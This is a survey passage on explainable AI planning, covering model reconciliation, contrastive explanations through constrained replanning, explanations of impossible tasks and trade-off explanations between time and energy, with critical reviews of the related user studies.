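*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tests the approach in a mock search and rescue mission. A robot works inside a damaged building while a human commander outside has only an old map. Rubble has closed some paths and new ones may have opened, so the robot's best route can look wrong on the commander's map.

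In the first of two studies, participants played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's map. The researchers asked 12 people to make sure the teammate could see that the plan was correct and optimal. Most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. The researchers gave another 10 people the same instruction but also asked them to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. So people can produce these explanations, but they don't necessarily do so unprompted.

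Participants were also more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added their own notes, including comparisons of the plan's cost with that of alternatives.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a plan on their own map and were asked to judge whether it was optimal or merely valid. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. They could skip a map without a penalty. Participants who asked for an explanation usually judged the plan correctly, and most agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand. However, the researchers didn't compare their accuracy with that of people who answered without an explanation, so it's unclear how much the explanations helped.

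A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by choosing a plan that already looks right on the commander's map. Plans that matched the commander's expectations had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best plans, which needed an average of 2.5 corrections to explain. This option doesn't exist for the blocked road, because the robot can't carry out the plan the coordinator expects.

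Even when the plan was optimal on their own map, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Asking carried only a small penalty, so caution was sensible. The researchers also point out that people aren't perfect planners and may fail to find the best route even on an accurate map.

### When nobody knows the user's model

In both papers, the program had an exact copy of the user's model. This is a serious objection to the method, because a real coordinator is unlikely to write down everything she believes about the roads, the battery and the robot's arm. Researchers have found several ways to work without an exact copy.

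In *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) assume that the user's model is an abstraction of the planner's, meaning a simpler version with some facts missing. For example, if an abstraction leaves out whether a route is open, the robot can use every route in that model. The program isn't given the user's abstraction, but it can infer something about it from the alternative plan she suggests.

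One of their examples is a rover that may drill a rock sample only if its battery is more than 75 per cent full. The rover plans to visit its lander first to recharge. An observer who knows nothing about the battery asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock, and the program explains the 75 per cent rule. An engineer who knows the rule suggests charging from the solar panels on the way, and the program tells her that the panels aren't active. The plan is the same, but the program gives each person the fact they are missing.

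The program can do this without identifying the user's exact model, because adding conditions to a model can only rule plans out. If a suggested plan fails in a very simple model once the battery rule is included, it also fails in every more detailed model that includes the rule. The program therefore looks for the smallest set of facts that makes the suggested plan fail in the simplest models the user might have. The method also works if the user has false beliefs, but the program then has to consider every fact in the planner's model as a possible source of error.

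Sreedharan and colleagues tested with 28 students whether explanations are more helpful when they leave out details of the model. The students had five minutes to solve a puzzle in which they pushed boxes around a grid, and nobody told them the conditions of each action. When they tried an impossible action, half received an explanation based on the full model and half received one based on an abstraction of it. The group with the simpler explanations finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for the other group, and reported a lower mental workload. These results are encouraging, but the groups were small and the paper reports no statistical test of the differences.

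### Simple enough to check

A plan can puzzle a user even when her model is entirely correct. The coordinator may know about the rubble and the energy use of every drive but not have worked out that the detour through the lookout beats the tunnel by 2 units. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025), in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, call this the inferential capability gap.

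Their example is a kitchen robot that can't bake a cake. Its full model includes its arm movements and the chance that it drops something, and no user could check by hand that every possible plan fails. So the program simplifies the model step by step, as long as the cake remains impossible. It can ignore the arm movements and the drops, and consider only the batter instead of the whole cake. The result is a small model in which mixing batter requires a whisk and the robot doesn't have one.

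The simplifications must not add limits that the real task doesn't have. Ignoring slips makes the task easier, so if the robot can't make a cake even when nothing slips, it can't make one in reality either. But a task that is possible in the simplified model may still be impossible in the full one.

The program then adds what the paper calls an explanatory witness, an illustration of why the claim is true in the simplified model. For the cake, this is an imagined attempt that goes well until it fails at the mixing step. For the coordinator, the witness for the claim that no plan uses less than 14 units might be the tunnel plan, which uses 16. A single example makes the claim easier to believe, but it can't rule out every other plan.

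Under this framework, the program has to estimate how much the user can work out, as well as any facts she may be missing. Nobody has a precise measure of this ability, so Sreedharan and colleagues use substitutes, such as the time an automated reasoner takes to check the claim.

### Letting the user correct the robot

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, infer the mismatch from the user's question. Their robot is an arm on a wheelchair that helps people with severe motor impairments in the home. If the user asks why it can't grasp the greenish cup, a language model looks for a matching object and action in the robot's own records. There are five possible results:

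- The robot doesn't know this type of object.
- It knows the type but hasn't detected one nearby.
- It has never learned the action.
- It knows the action, but a condition isn't met.
- There is no mismatch, and the robot can do what the user wants.

The user can also correct the system. If the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can reply that it is closed, and the system updates the robot's records. The earlier methods have no such step, because they treat the planner's model as correct. If workers had cleared the rubble an hour ago, model reconciliation would replace the coordinator's correct belief with the planner's outdated one.

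Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded or constructed situations, with three runs of each. Its explanations were correct every time when the robot hadn't detected an object, and 79 per cent of the time when a condition was unmet. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's records. For example, a kitchen cabinet was stored as "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised accuracy for unmet conditions to 92 per cent. The same language model did worse in every test when it had only the camera image and a general description of the robot, without the robot's records.

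The researchers used a fairly small language model, Mistral Small 3.2, and haven't yet run a user study. Their system also answers a narrower question than the coordinator's. It can explain why the robot can't do something, but not why one possible plan is better than another.

### When there is no plan at all

Sometimes the planner reports only that the task is impossible. A list of conflicting goals can show which goals to drop, but if the delivery is impossible on its own, the list contains only the delivery and doesn't show why it is impossible.

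*Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) looks for the point at which every attempt gets stuck. It uses landmarks, which are conditions that every valid plan must meet at some stage. For the delivery, the robot must at some point be carrying the kit and must later be at the site. An impossible task has no valid plans to extract landmarks from, so the program takes them from a simpler version of the task.

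Suppose a landslide has closed the road, the tunnel and the track between the lookout and the site. The program would proceed in three steps:

1. It finds the simplest version of the task that is still impossible. This version needs to include which routes are open, but it can leave out the battery.
2. It simplifies once more by ignoring the closures. The task now has valid plans, and they share three landmarks in a fixed order: the robot is carrying the kit, the robot is at the site, and the kit is at the site.
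3. It puts the closures back and tests the landmarks in order. The robot can pick up the kit, but it can't reach the site.

The answer is then that the robot must reach the site to deliver the kit, but all the routes there are closed. The same method works if the task is possible but the user's own requirement rules out every plan. In the paper's taxi example, a woman wants one taxi for herself and three friends. Any such trip would at some point have three passengers in the car, and a new city rule allows only two.

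Sreedharan and colleagues asked paid workers on the website Mechanical Turk to choose between explanations. Participants read a conversation in which Bob has to tell Alice why her idea for delivering a package won't work. In the first test, 37 of 39 preferred an explanation that named the unreachable landmark, alone or with one failed plan, to a list of three failed plans. This is good evidence that people dislike long lists of failures.

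In the second test, 60 people chose between seeing the landmark alone, one failed plan alone, or both. About 75 per cent chose an option that included the landmark, and 44 per cent chose both. The 75 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the three options included the landmark and random choices would have given 67 per cent. Neither test measured whether people understood the problem better afterwards.

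### Why a small change makes a plan worse

More often the task remains possible after the user adds a requirement, but the new plan is worse. In *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024) look for the details of the planning model that make it worse. They remove details from both versions of the problem, with and without the requirement, until the two plans are about equally good.

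In their example, a driver has to deliver meat to one place and cereals to another. Delivering the cereals first takes 25 minutes and delivering the meat first takes 35, but meat spoils after 22 minutes without refrigeration. The best plan is to take the refrigerated truck and deliver the cereals first. If the user insists on the ordinary truck, the meat has to go first and the plan takes 10 minutes longer. When the program removes the rule that meat spoils, the ordinary truck can also finish in 25 minutes, so spoilage is a cause of the difference.

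The program tries removing single details first and then combinations. In this small problem it tested 585 combinations, and 489 of them made the plans about equally good. Eight tied for best by the program's standards, which favour removing few details and leaving the original plan's quality unchanged. The first of the eight removed whether food is in a truck, so that the refrigerated truck could keep the meat fresh from the depot while the ordinary truck delivered it. This result is valid by the program's definition, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

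The program can also be slow. It took 20 seconds to find its first explanation for the delivery, but almost three hours for a rover task that the added requirement had made impossible.

To find out which details people would choose, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, asked 20 people to explain such differences themselves. Each person answered eight questions about four problems, which gave 160 explanations. The researchers then removed the details that people had mentioned and measured two things:

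convergence = 1 − (difference between the two plans after removal) / (difference before)

perturbation = (change in the original plan's quality) / (original plan's quality)

The spoiling rule gives an ideal explanation, which has a convergence of 1 because it accounts for the whole difference and a perturbation of 0 because it leaves the original plan as good as it was.

The blocked road is a weaker explanation. Suppose the coordinator insists that the robot visit the site before the lookout. The robot then has to take the tunnel, which raises the total from 14 units to 16. If the road were open, both plans would use 10 units. The rubble therefore explains the whole difference (a convergence of 1), but removing it also changes the original plan (a perturbation of 4/14, or 0.29).

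Of the 160 explanations, 151 mentioned at least one detail that the researchers could remove in this way. There were 265 such mentions in all:

| Effect of removing the detail | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Removes the whole difference and leaves the original plan as good as before | 127 |
| Removes the whole difference but changes the original plan's quality | 32 |
| Removes part of the difference | 58 |
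| Makes no difference | 48 |

The researchers recommend that programs look for details of the first type and keep explanations minimal. The evidence for keeping them minimal is weak, since only 71 of the 151 explanations relied on a single detail.

People were also wrong fairly often. In a satellite task, many attributed the extra time to switching on and calibrating a second camera, but the satellite could do both while it was busy with something else. A program that copied human explanations too closely would repeat such mistakes.

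Of the 265 mentions, 114 were about conditions of actions, such as the rule that a rover can send data only when its lander is in view. Another 101 were about how long an action takes. Durations are part of the planning model, but they made these plans worse only because the tasks ranked plans by time. If the tasks had ranked plans by energy, "the train takes longer to build" would not have explained why a plan was worse.

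## How is the choice of one action over another explained by cost or time?

The time a drive takes is a reason to choose one route over another only if the planner ranks plans by time. An answer to "Why the tunnel rather than the road?" has to give a reason of this kind, because both routes lead to the site and the goal therefore doesn't explain the choice.

Lipton's rule for contrastive explanations, as Krarup and colleagues summarise it, is that an answer to "why A rather than B?" must cite a cause of A that has no counterpart in the history of B's not happening. Suppose a planner sends a kit to a site through a tunnel rather than by road. "The kit has to reach the site" does not satisfy the rule, because it applies equally to both routes. Nor does "The tunnel is open" if the road is also open. "The tunnel takes 4 minutes" does satisfy it if the planner minimises time, because the road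 drive takes 10.

That answer compares two drives, but a different route can also change the rest of the plan. A program has to plan again to find the total cost of an alternative.

### Planning again with the user's alternative

Krarup and colleagues answer contrastive questions in five steps:

1. The user asks a question about the plan.
2. The program turns the foil into a constraint.
3. It adds the constraint to the original task, which gives a restricted model.
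4. The planner solves the restricted model.
5. The program shows the user the new plan beside the original one.

A constraint φ is a condition that a plan either meets or fails, such as "the robot never drives through the tunnel". Adding φ to the original task Π, which includes the goal and criterion, gives the restricted model Π × φ. Every plan for Π × φ must be a valid plan for Π that also meets φ.

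A restricted model therefore never adds plans, it only removes some. If C\*(Π) is the cost of the best plan for Π, it follows that

C\*(Π × φ) ≥ C\*(Π)

and the difference between the two sides is the price of the user's alternative. The price of avoiding the tunnel is 27 − 21 = 6 minutes.

This method only requires the user and the planner to use the same names for actions and objects. Unlike model reconciliation, it doesn't require a copy of the user's beliefs.

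### How to forbid a tunnel

PDDL has no command for "don't use this action", so the program has to express the constraint with ordinary facts, actions and goals. To forbid the tunnel, it makes four changes:

| Part of the task | Change |
|---|---|
| Facts | There is a new fact, "the tunnel is unused". |
| Starting state | The new fact is true. |
| Actions | Driving through the tunnel makes it false. |
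| Goal | It must be true at the end. |

In the notation for planning tasks, each tunnel drive *a* gets a longer list of facts that it makes false:

DEL′(*a*) = DEL(*a*) ∪ {unused}

No action makes the fact true again, so a plan that uses the tunnel can't reach the new goal. The planner needs no changes, because it receives what looks like any other task. The program then uses VAL to check that the new plan is valid for the original task.

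The same method can also force an action into the plan. To make the plan use the road, the program adds the fact "the robot has driven to the site by road", which is false at the start and becomes true when the robot makes that drive. The program also adds this fact to the goal. Krarup and colleagues wrote similar translations for all seven types of contrastive question they had collected from users, including those about order and timing.

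The exact constraint matters, even in the rescue robot's small task. These are the best plans under the time criterion:

| Constraint | Best plan | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tunnel to the site, then lookout and base | 21 |
| No tunnel drive from base to site | Lookout, then site, then home through the tunnel | 22 |
| No tunnel drive in either direction | Road to the site, then lookout and base | 27 |
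| A road drive from base to site | Road to the site, then lookout and base | 27 |

The translation for "why is this action in the plan?" forbids a single action with particular objects. For the tunnel drive to the site, it would produce the second row, and the coordinator would learn that the tunnel saves one minute. If she wanted to compare the tunnel with the road, the correct figure is six minutes.

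Forcing an action into a plan creates a different problem, because the planner may include the action to no purpose. In Krarup and colleagues' running example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets in a warehouse with six shelves. The original plan takes 20 minutes. If the user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the planner produces a plan in which he prepares it but the shelf is never used. The rest of the plan is much the same as before, and the whole takes 23 minutes.

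A stricter translation requires the action to contribute to a goal. The plan then takes 29 minutes, and Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 only to pick it up again. This shows how complying with the request makes the plan worse, but it reveals little about whether preparing shelf 4 could ever be sensible.

### Inserting an action and carrying on

Fox and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler method. The program follows the original plan until the point where the user disagrees, carries out the user's action instead and plans again from there. They noticed that the planner might then undo the user's action and return to the original plan.

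Suppose the coordinator asks why the robot doesn't visit the lookout first. The program has the robot load the kit and drive to the lookout. A planner that accepts any valid plan could then send the robot straight back to base and through the tunnel as before. This plan takes 38 minutes and uses 25 of the battery's 30 units, so it is valid. The coordinator would conclude that her idea adds 17 minutes, although a sensible plan that visits the lookout first takes only one minute longer than the original.

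One remedy is to forbid the planner to return to the state in which the user's action was inserted. However, as Fox and colleagues point out, the planner could still rejoin the original plan a few steps later. The ban might not even stop the robot from turning back, because it would reach the base with 9 units less in its battery, which counts as a different state.

If the two plans do rejoin, the program can compare the costs of the stretches where they differ. For A followed by *k* further actions in the original plan, and B followed by *k* actions in the alternative, the costs are

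C_A = c(A) + c(α₁) + … + c(α_k)

C_B = c(B) + c(β₁) + … + c(β_k)

For the tunnel and the road, each stretch is a single drive, so the comparison is 4 minutes against 10.

Krarup and colleagues used this method only for questions about why the plan uses one action rather than another at a particular moment. Its drawback is that the earlier actions stay fixed, even though they prepared for a different plan. In the warehouse, a user asks why Tom prepares shelf 6 instead of picking up the pallet waiting there. If Tom picked it up then, both robots would be carrying pallets and no shelf would be ready to receive them. A robot carrying a pallet can't prepare a shelf, so the task would be impossible.

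But if the program only requires Tom to pick up that pallet at some point, the planner finds a plan that takes 23.5 minutes, which is 3.5 minutes slower. The suggestion is impossible only under the first reading, so that answer would mislead a user who wanted to know whether Tom could share the carrying.

### When the alternative turns out better

An alternative plan can't improve on the original's cost or time if both plans are optimal. Most planners don't guarantee optimal plans, so the alternative can turn out to be better.

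For example, the planner might have stopped at the 22-minute plan that visits the lookout first. If the coordinator asks why the robot doesn't go straight to the site, the program forbids the drive from base to lookout, and the planner may now find the 21-minute tunnel plan. This plan is also valid for the original task, so the first plan was not the best, and neither cost nor time can justify choosing it. Krarup and colleagues recommend that the system acknowledge the improvement and show where it comes from.

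The opposite mistake, forbidding too much, is harder to notice. If the tunnel is forbidden in both directions, a planner might return a 28-minute plan that visits the lookout first and comes home by road. The comparison would then overstate the tunnel's advantage by a minute. If the planner doesn't guarantee optimal plans, a worse second plan is evidence, but not proof, that the alternative is worse.

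The right answer therefore depends on how the two plans compare:

| New plan | What the program can tell the user |
|---|---|
| Worse | The original plan is better by this many minutes, as far as the planner could find out. |
| Equally good | The criterion doesn't favour either plan. |
| Better | The user's suggestion improves the plan. |
| None found | The alternative is impossible, or the planner ran out of time. |

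Fox and colleagues think it is usually acceptable to show that the original plan is no worse than the alternative. That may satisfy a user who suspects a mistake, but if the two plans tie, the reason the planner chose one over the other would have to come from its search.

### Worse, but why?

Even a correct comparison can leave the user puzzled. In Fox and colleagues' example with two rovers, the user wants to know why Rover0 took the rock sample and not Rover1, so the user forbids Rover0 to take it and plans again. In the new plan, Rover1 does all the work, and the plan takes 63 units of time instead of 53. The answer is therefore that the alternative leads to a worse plan. Fox and colleagues admit that this is not very satisfactory, because it doesn't explain why Rover1 has to do everything.

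The user can ask a follow-up question. When the researchers required Rover0 to do something, the planner kept the same plan and added one pointless drive for Rover0. When they required Rover0 to achieve a goal without taking the rock sample, the planner found no plan.

The real reason was in the planning model. Rover0 couldn't reach the soil sample, and only Rover1 had a camera that worked for the required photo, so the rock sample was the only job Rover0 could do. It took three rounds of planning to get close to this explanation, and the researchers still had to read the model to find it.

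In the warehouse, a user asks why Tom drives from shelf 1 to shelf 2 after preparing every shelf that the robots need. Without that drive, the plan takes 23.5 minutes instead of 20. Two robots can't occupy the same place, so Tom leaves to let Jerry deliver a pallet to shelf 1. This causal chain is more informative than the difference in time, although the difference seems to be a complete answer at the level of the criterion.

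The question about Tom's drive has the same form as "why does the robot drive through the tunnel?", but the best answer is at a different level. The user has overlooked the purpose of Tom's drive, whereas the purpose of the tunnel drive is obvious and the user needs a reason to prefer it. A program can't distinguish these cases by wording alone, so it would be sensible to give both the causal chain and the cost.

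The six-minute difference between the tunnel and road plans is easy to explain because it comes from the one step in which they differ. Larger plans may differ in many steps. Krarup and colleagues list three things a user should learn from a comparison: which actions differ, how the differences affect the criterion, and how the causal links differ. Their interface colours the actions that are new, missing or moved and displays the total costs, but users have to work out the rest themselves.

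### Asking one question after another

A user can add a second constraint to the first. After seeing the 27-minute plan without the tunnel, the coordinator may ask for the lookout first as well, and the best plan then takes 28 minutes. She can also go back to the original task and try a different constraint.

Krarup and colleagues describe several ways this process can end. She may decide that the original plan was right, accept one of the alternatives or reject all of them. Accepting an alternative doesn't necessarily mean the planner made a mistake. If she knows that people are sheltering in the tunnel, losing six minutes may be worthwhile to keep the robot out. The original plan didn't account for these people because nobody had included them in the task.

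Repeated questions can also stand in for a constraint that the program can't express. In the researchers' example, a user wants to know why a pallet took so long to arrive. None of the seven question types covers the time between two actions, but the user can move the pickup and the delivery closer together one question at a time.

### Is replanning fast enough?

Users won't ask many questions if each answer takes far longer to compute than the original plan did. Krarup and colleagues tested how long answers take with a planner called POPF, on twelve competition tasks about scheduling a space station crew, stacking crates and running lifts. For each task they generated ten random questions of each of the seven types, making 840 questions. The planner had three minutes per question, or six for one especially hard task.

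For every task, the median question added less than four seconds to planning time. However, one question added 117 seconds, and another saved 245 seconds, almost all the time the planner had needed for the original task. A constraint can make planning easier by ruling out a part of the search that would not lead to a plan.

The planner found no plan for 86 of the 840 questions, about 10 per cent. In 30 of these cases the question forbade an action, and 20 of the 30 came from the two easiest crew-scheduling tasks, where the planner found no plan for any question of this kind. The plan for one of these tasks had only 12 actions, so every action may have been necessary. But the researchers had discarded and replaced questions that the planner could prove impossible, so nobody knows whether plans exist for the remaining 86. The interface reports only that the planner obtained no plan.

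In the test, many random constraints on the harder tasks also led to better plans than the original, although none targeted a weakness that a person had spotted. The largest improvement shortened a crate-stacking plan of 256 time units by 85, about a third. So, at least for hard tasks and a planner like this one, the possibility that a user's alternative is better deserves as much attention as the cases where it is worse.

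A second test added up to 12 random constraints, one after another, to each of 30 tasks. The planner had five minutes each time and could still solve 20 tasks with all 12 constraints. Only three tasks failed within the first five constraints, roughly as many questions as participants asked in the user study. When a task became much harder, the cause was usually a single constraint rather than the gradual build-up. The test left out questions that replace an action at a given moment, because they fix part of the plan and so make the remaining task smaller.

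### What users thought of the comparisons

Krarup and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers, mostly students, engineers, software developers or researchers, to explore the warehouse plan until they were satisfied or no longer found it useful. All 20 could ask questions and see the resulting plans. For ten people, the interface also highlighted the differences between the plans and their costs. The other ten saw the two plans side by side without highlighting.

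| | With highlighting | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Average time in minutes | 24.2 | 21.1 |
| Median satisfaction rating, out of 5 | 4 | 3 |

The researchers interpret a rating of 4 as "somewhat agree" that the explanations were satisfying, and 3 as neutral. (Elsewhere they describe the scale as running from 1 for "strongly agree" to 5 for "strongly disagree", which is presumably a slip.)

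They report a highly significant difference between the groups (t = 5.57, p of about 0.0000001). With one score per person, the same t would give a p-value hundreds of times larger, so they probably counted each person's ratings of several statements as separate observations. Ratings from one person tend to be correlated, so the evidence for highlighting is weaker than the p-value suggests.

The study also doesn't show whether seeing an alternative plan helps, because both groups saw one. It didn't test what the participants had understood either, so someone could be satisfied with the comparison and still not know that Tom has to get out of Jerry's way.

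Written comments from the group with highlighting suggest that this was a gap. Participants liked seeing how a change affected the plan, but one wanted to see "the logic behind the reason" for an action, another expected an argument for using one thing over anything else, and a third would have preferred the explanation as a sentence.

In an earlier version of the paper, Krarup and colleagues conclude that users want a deeper explanation than highlighting can give. They suggest using the causal links of both plans and leaving out whatever the plans have in common. For the coordinator, such an explanation might be: "Without the tunnel, the robot needs another way to reach the site with the kit. The road is the quickest, but it takes six minutes longer." This gives the purpose of the drive and the extra time it takes, without mentioning the photo or the trip home.

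To generate this sentence, the program has to do more than produce two plans and calculate the difference in cost or time. It also has to recognise that the road replaces the tunnel as the means of getting to the site. Krarup and colleagues point out that asking for B instead of A to achieve a particular result is substantially harder to translate than forbidding A and requiring B. A plan can contain both the road drive and the delivery without using the drive to make the delivery.

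### Plans with continuous change

Replanning is harder when the task includes quantities that change continuously, such as a car's speed as it accelerates or brakes. Systems that combine such changes with separate events or decisions are called hybrid systems. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* adapts the method to these systems, in a framework that its author, Mir Md Sajid Sarwar, first published with colleagues in 2020.

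The framework also covers questions about the plan as a whole, such as whether it could take less time or use fewer actions. After finding one alternative plan, an accompanying tool keeps searching for the best one it can find. It does this by changing the task repeatedly and narrowing the range by bisection, halving it each time.

To check the 27-minute road plan, a search of this kind could look for a plan without the tunnel that takes at most 13 minutes, then 20, 23, 25 and 26. If all five limits are impossible to meet, 27 minutes is the shortest possible time without the tunnel, in whole minutes. The coordinator could then be confident that the tunnel saves six minutes and that the planner hadn't just found a poor alternative.

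This conclusion depends on knowing that the requests are impossible. No procedure can decide in every case whether a plan exists for a hybrid system, so a planner may fail to find a plan even when there is one. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* therefore adds a check that tries to prove, within set bounds, that no plan can reach the goal. If the check succeeds, the program can tell the user that the alternative is impossible within those bounds.

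## What if cost and time favour different actions?

The tunnel is six minutes faster than the road but uses six more units of energy. A coordinator who knows this may not accept "the tunnel is quicker" as an answer, since she could reply that the road uses less energy. The answer is complete if the planner ranks plans by time alone, but if the planner also considers energy, the answer leaves out why time mattered more.

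### Two measures, two best plans

One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The tunnel plan takes 21 minutes and 16 units, so it dominates the plan of visiting the lookout first and coming home through the tunnel, which takes 22 minutes and 17 units. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other valid plan dominates it. The robot has two such plans, one by tunnel and one by road, so the planner needs another criterion to choose between them.

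A common standard is a weighted sum, which turns several quantities into one score. Let *w* be the number of minutes that one unit of energy is worth. The score of a plan is then its minutes plus *w* times its energy, and the lowest score wins:

tunnel: 21 + 16*w*

road: 27 + 10*w*

The tunnel wins if 21 + 16*w* < 27 + 10*w*, which means that *w* is below 1.

| *w* | Tunnel | Road | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
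| 0 (only time counts) | 21 | 27 | Tunnel |
| 0.5 | 29 | 32 | Tunnel |
| 1 | 37 | 37 | Tie |
| 2 | 53 | 47 | Road |

The full answer to "Why the tunnel?" is therefore that the tunnel saves 6 minutes but costs 6 units more, and the planner's criterion gives more weight to a minute than to a unit of cost.

It helps to report cost and time separately. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that is asked why it ran into a vase. A robot with a single combined score could say only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451. A robot that kept its objectives separate could say that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5 per cent. The owner could then object that the robot had overestimated the danger to the dog, which would be a mistake in the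 planning model, or that such a small risk was acceptable, which would be a disagreement about the optimisation criterion.

A weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable compromise whatever the weight. Suppose a forest track also led to the site and took 8 minutes and 7 units. A plan using it would take 25 minutes and 14 units in total, and neither of the other two plans would dominate it. But its score, 25 + 14*w*, beats the tunnel's only if *w* is above 2 and the road's only if *w* is below 0.5, so no weight would make the planner choose it. If the coordinator asked why the robot never takes the track, the answer would have to be that the planner uses a weighted sum. A different criterion, such as "the fastest plan that uses at most 15 units", would choose the track.

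### Stating the trade-off

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a method that generates this kind of answer. Its example is a robot that drives through a building and may bump into obstacles. Because collisions happen by chance, the planner produces a policy, which gives an action for every state the robot might reach, rather than a fixed sequence of actions. The planner ranks policies by a weighted sum of expected travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness.

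The method first expresses each policy in quantities that users understand. This is easy for minutes and collisions. It is harder for intrusiveness, because the designers assign penalty points to private and semi-private areas, and a total of these points would mean nothing to a user. The explanation instead gives the number of locations at each level of intrusiveness, for example that the robot will be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two.

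For each quantity, the program then searches for an alternative Pareto-optimal policy that improves on the chosen one by some minimum amount, so that the two aren't almost identical. It does this by putting an upper limit on that quantity and minimising the weighted sum with that quantity's weight made very small. If no policy does better on a quantity, the program reports that its value is already the best possible.

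Finally, the program fills in a template. For the rescue robot, the result would be roughly: "I could use 6 fewer units of energy by taking the road to the site. However, this would take 6 minutes longer. I decided not to do that because the energy saved is not worth the extra time."

The last sentence is a valuing, the element that made explanations most popular in Winikoff and Sidorenko's bus ticket study. Without the figures, it would only repeat that the robot chose the tunnel. The figures show what the robot gained and gave up.

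However, they don't show the exact weight. The robot would give the same explanation with a *w* of 0.1 or 0.9. If on another day the tunnel still saved 6 minutes but used 10 more units than the road, the robot would take the tunnel with a *w* of 0.1 and the road with a *w* of 0.9. So the coordinator can use the explanation to judge today's choice, but she can't rely on it to predict later choices.

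### Can people tell when a plan doesn't suit them?

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether the explanations help people notice that a robot's priorities differ from their own. They recruited 106 people on Mechanical Turk and excluded 7 for invalid answers. Each participant received a list of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel time, to treat as their own preferences, and then judged three navigation plans. Half of the plans in the study were the best possible for the participant's prices, and the planner computed the other half with different, randomly chosen weights.

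The 49 people in the control group saw the robot's plan on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 people in the other group also saw one to three alternatives and an explanation of why the robot had rejected them. Everyone had to say whether the plan was the best available and how confident they were.

With explanations, the odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The paper also describes this group as 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds aren't probabilities. For a typical participant and question, the paper's regression implies roughly these rates of correct answers:

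| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's plan is the best | 68% | 89% |
| A better plan exists | 44% | 75% |

People who received no explanation did slightly worse than chance when a better plan than the robot's existed, and they were as confident as when the robot was right. Garlan (2021), in *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, notes that participants tended to agree with the robot when it gave no explanation.

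This is stronger evidence than satisfaction ratings, because the answers were either right or wrong. But the alternatives, rather than the sentence about what was "not worth" it, may have helped participants. They had exact prices and could use a calculator, so they could work out the cost of each alternative and compare it with that of the robot's plan. The study had no group that saw the alternatives without the robot's reasons. It also gave people preferences in dollars, which few users of a real robot would have.

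### When the price depends on the hour

In some tasks the same action costs more at one time than at another. *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (Liu, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) concerns a program that schedules a home's washer, dryer, dishwasher, electric car and battery for a week. Electricity prices change every hour, and the battery can sell power back to the grid. The planner searches for the cheapest schedule that meets the household's requirements, such as two dishwasher cycles a week.

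Users can ask what would happen if an appliance ran at a different time. The program replans with the user's alternative, as in Krarup and colleagues' work, and shows both schedules and how many pence the change would add to the bill. Since the planner's only criterion is money, the user has to decide whether the convenience of doing the laundry on Saturday morning is worth the extra pence.

The analysis covered 128 people from Prolific. Of these, 63 could ask questions and had to ask at least five about each of two fictional households, while the other 65 saw only the recommended schedules. Alice works during the day, and Bob works at night and has tighter time limits. Participants rated the schedules from 1 to 7, and the table gives the average for people with questions first:

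| Rating | Alice | p | Bob | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 5.72 and 5.34 | 0.033 | 5.63 and 5.02 | 0.01 |
| Helpfulness | 5.94 and 5.57 | 0.029 | 5.58 and 5.20 | 0.076 |
| Easy to understand | 5.58 and 5.22 | 0.055 | 5.33 and 5.08 | 0.169 |

All six differences favour the group with questions, but the evidence is modest. Liu and colleagues used one-sided tests, which assume that explanations can't do harm. Two-sided tests would double the p-values and leave only Bob's satisfaction below 0.05. The groups also had quite different experiences. The median time was 55 minutes with questions and 15 without, mostly because of waiting for the planner.

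The study found no significant improvement in how easy people thought the schedules were to understand, and it didn't test what they had actually understood. Some participants asked for a cost breakdown or the reasoning behind the choices. A single figure for the whole week doesn't show, for instance, that the dishwasher runs at night because electricity is cheap then.

### What would have to change?

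Another way to answer "Why not the road?" is to say what would make the road the right choice. Inverse optimisation does this by finding the smallest change in the costs or weights that would make the user's plan the best one, whereas ordinary optimisation finds the best plan for given costs and weights.

Suppose *c* lists the cost of every action and *x* lists how often a plan uses each one, so that *c* · *x* is the plan's total cost. If *x′* is the foil, the program looks for new costs *c′* that

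minimise ‖*c′* − *c*‖ subject to *c′* · *x′* ≤ *c′* · *x* for every valid plan *x*

The first part keeps the change small, and the second makes sure that no plan beats the foil. The answer depends on what the program may change:

- If it may change the weight, *w* has to rise to 1, where the tunnel and the road tie.
- If the planner ranks plans by time alone and the program may change only the road's travel time, the drive to the site has to take 4 minutes instead of 10.

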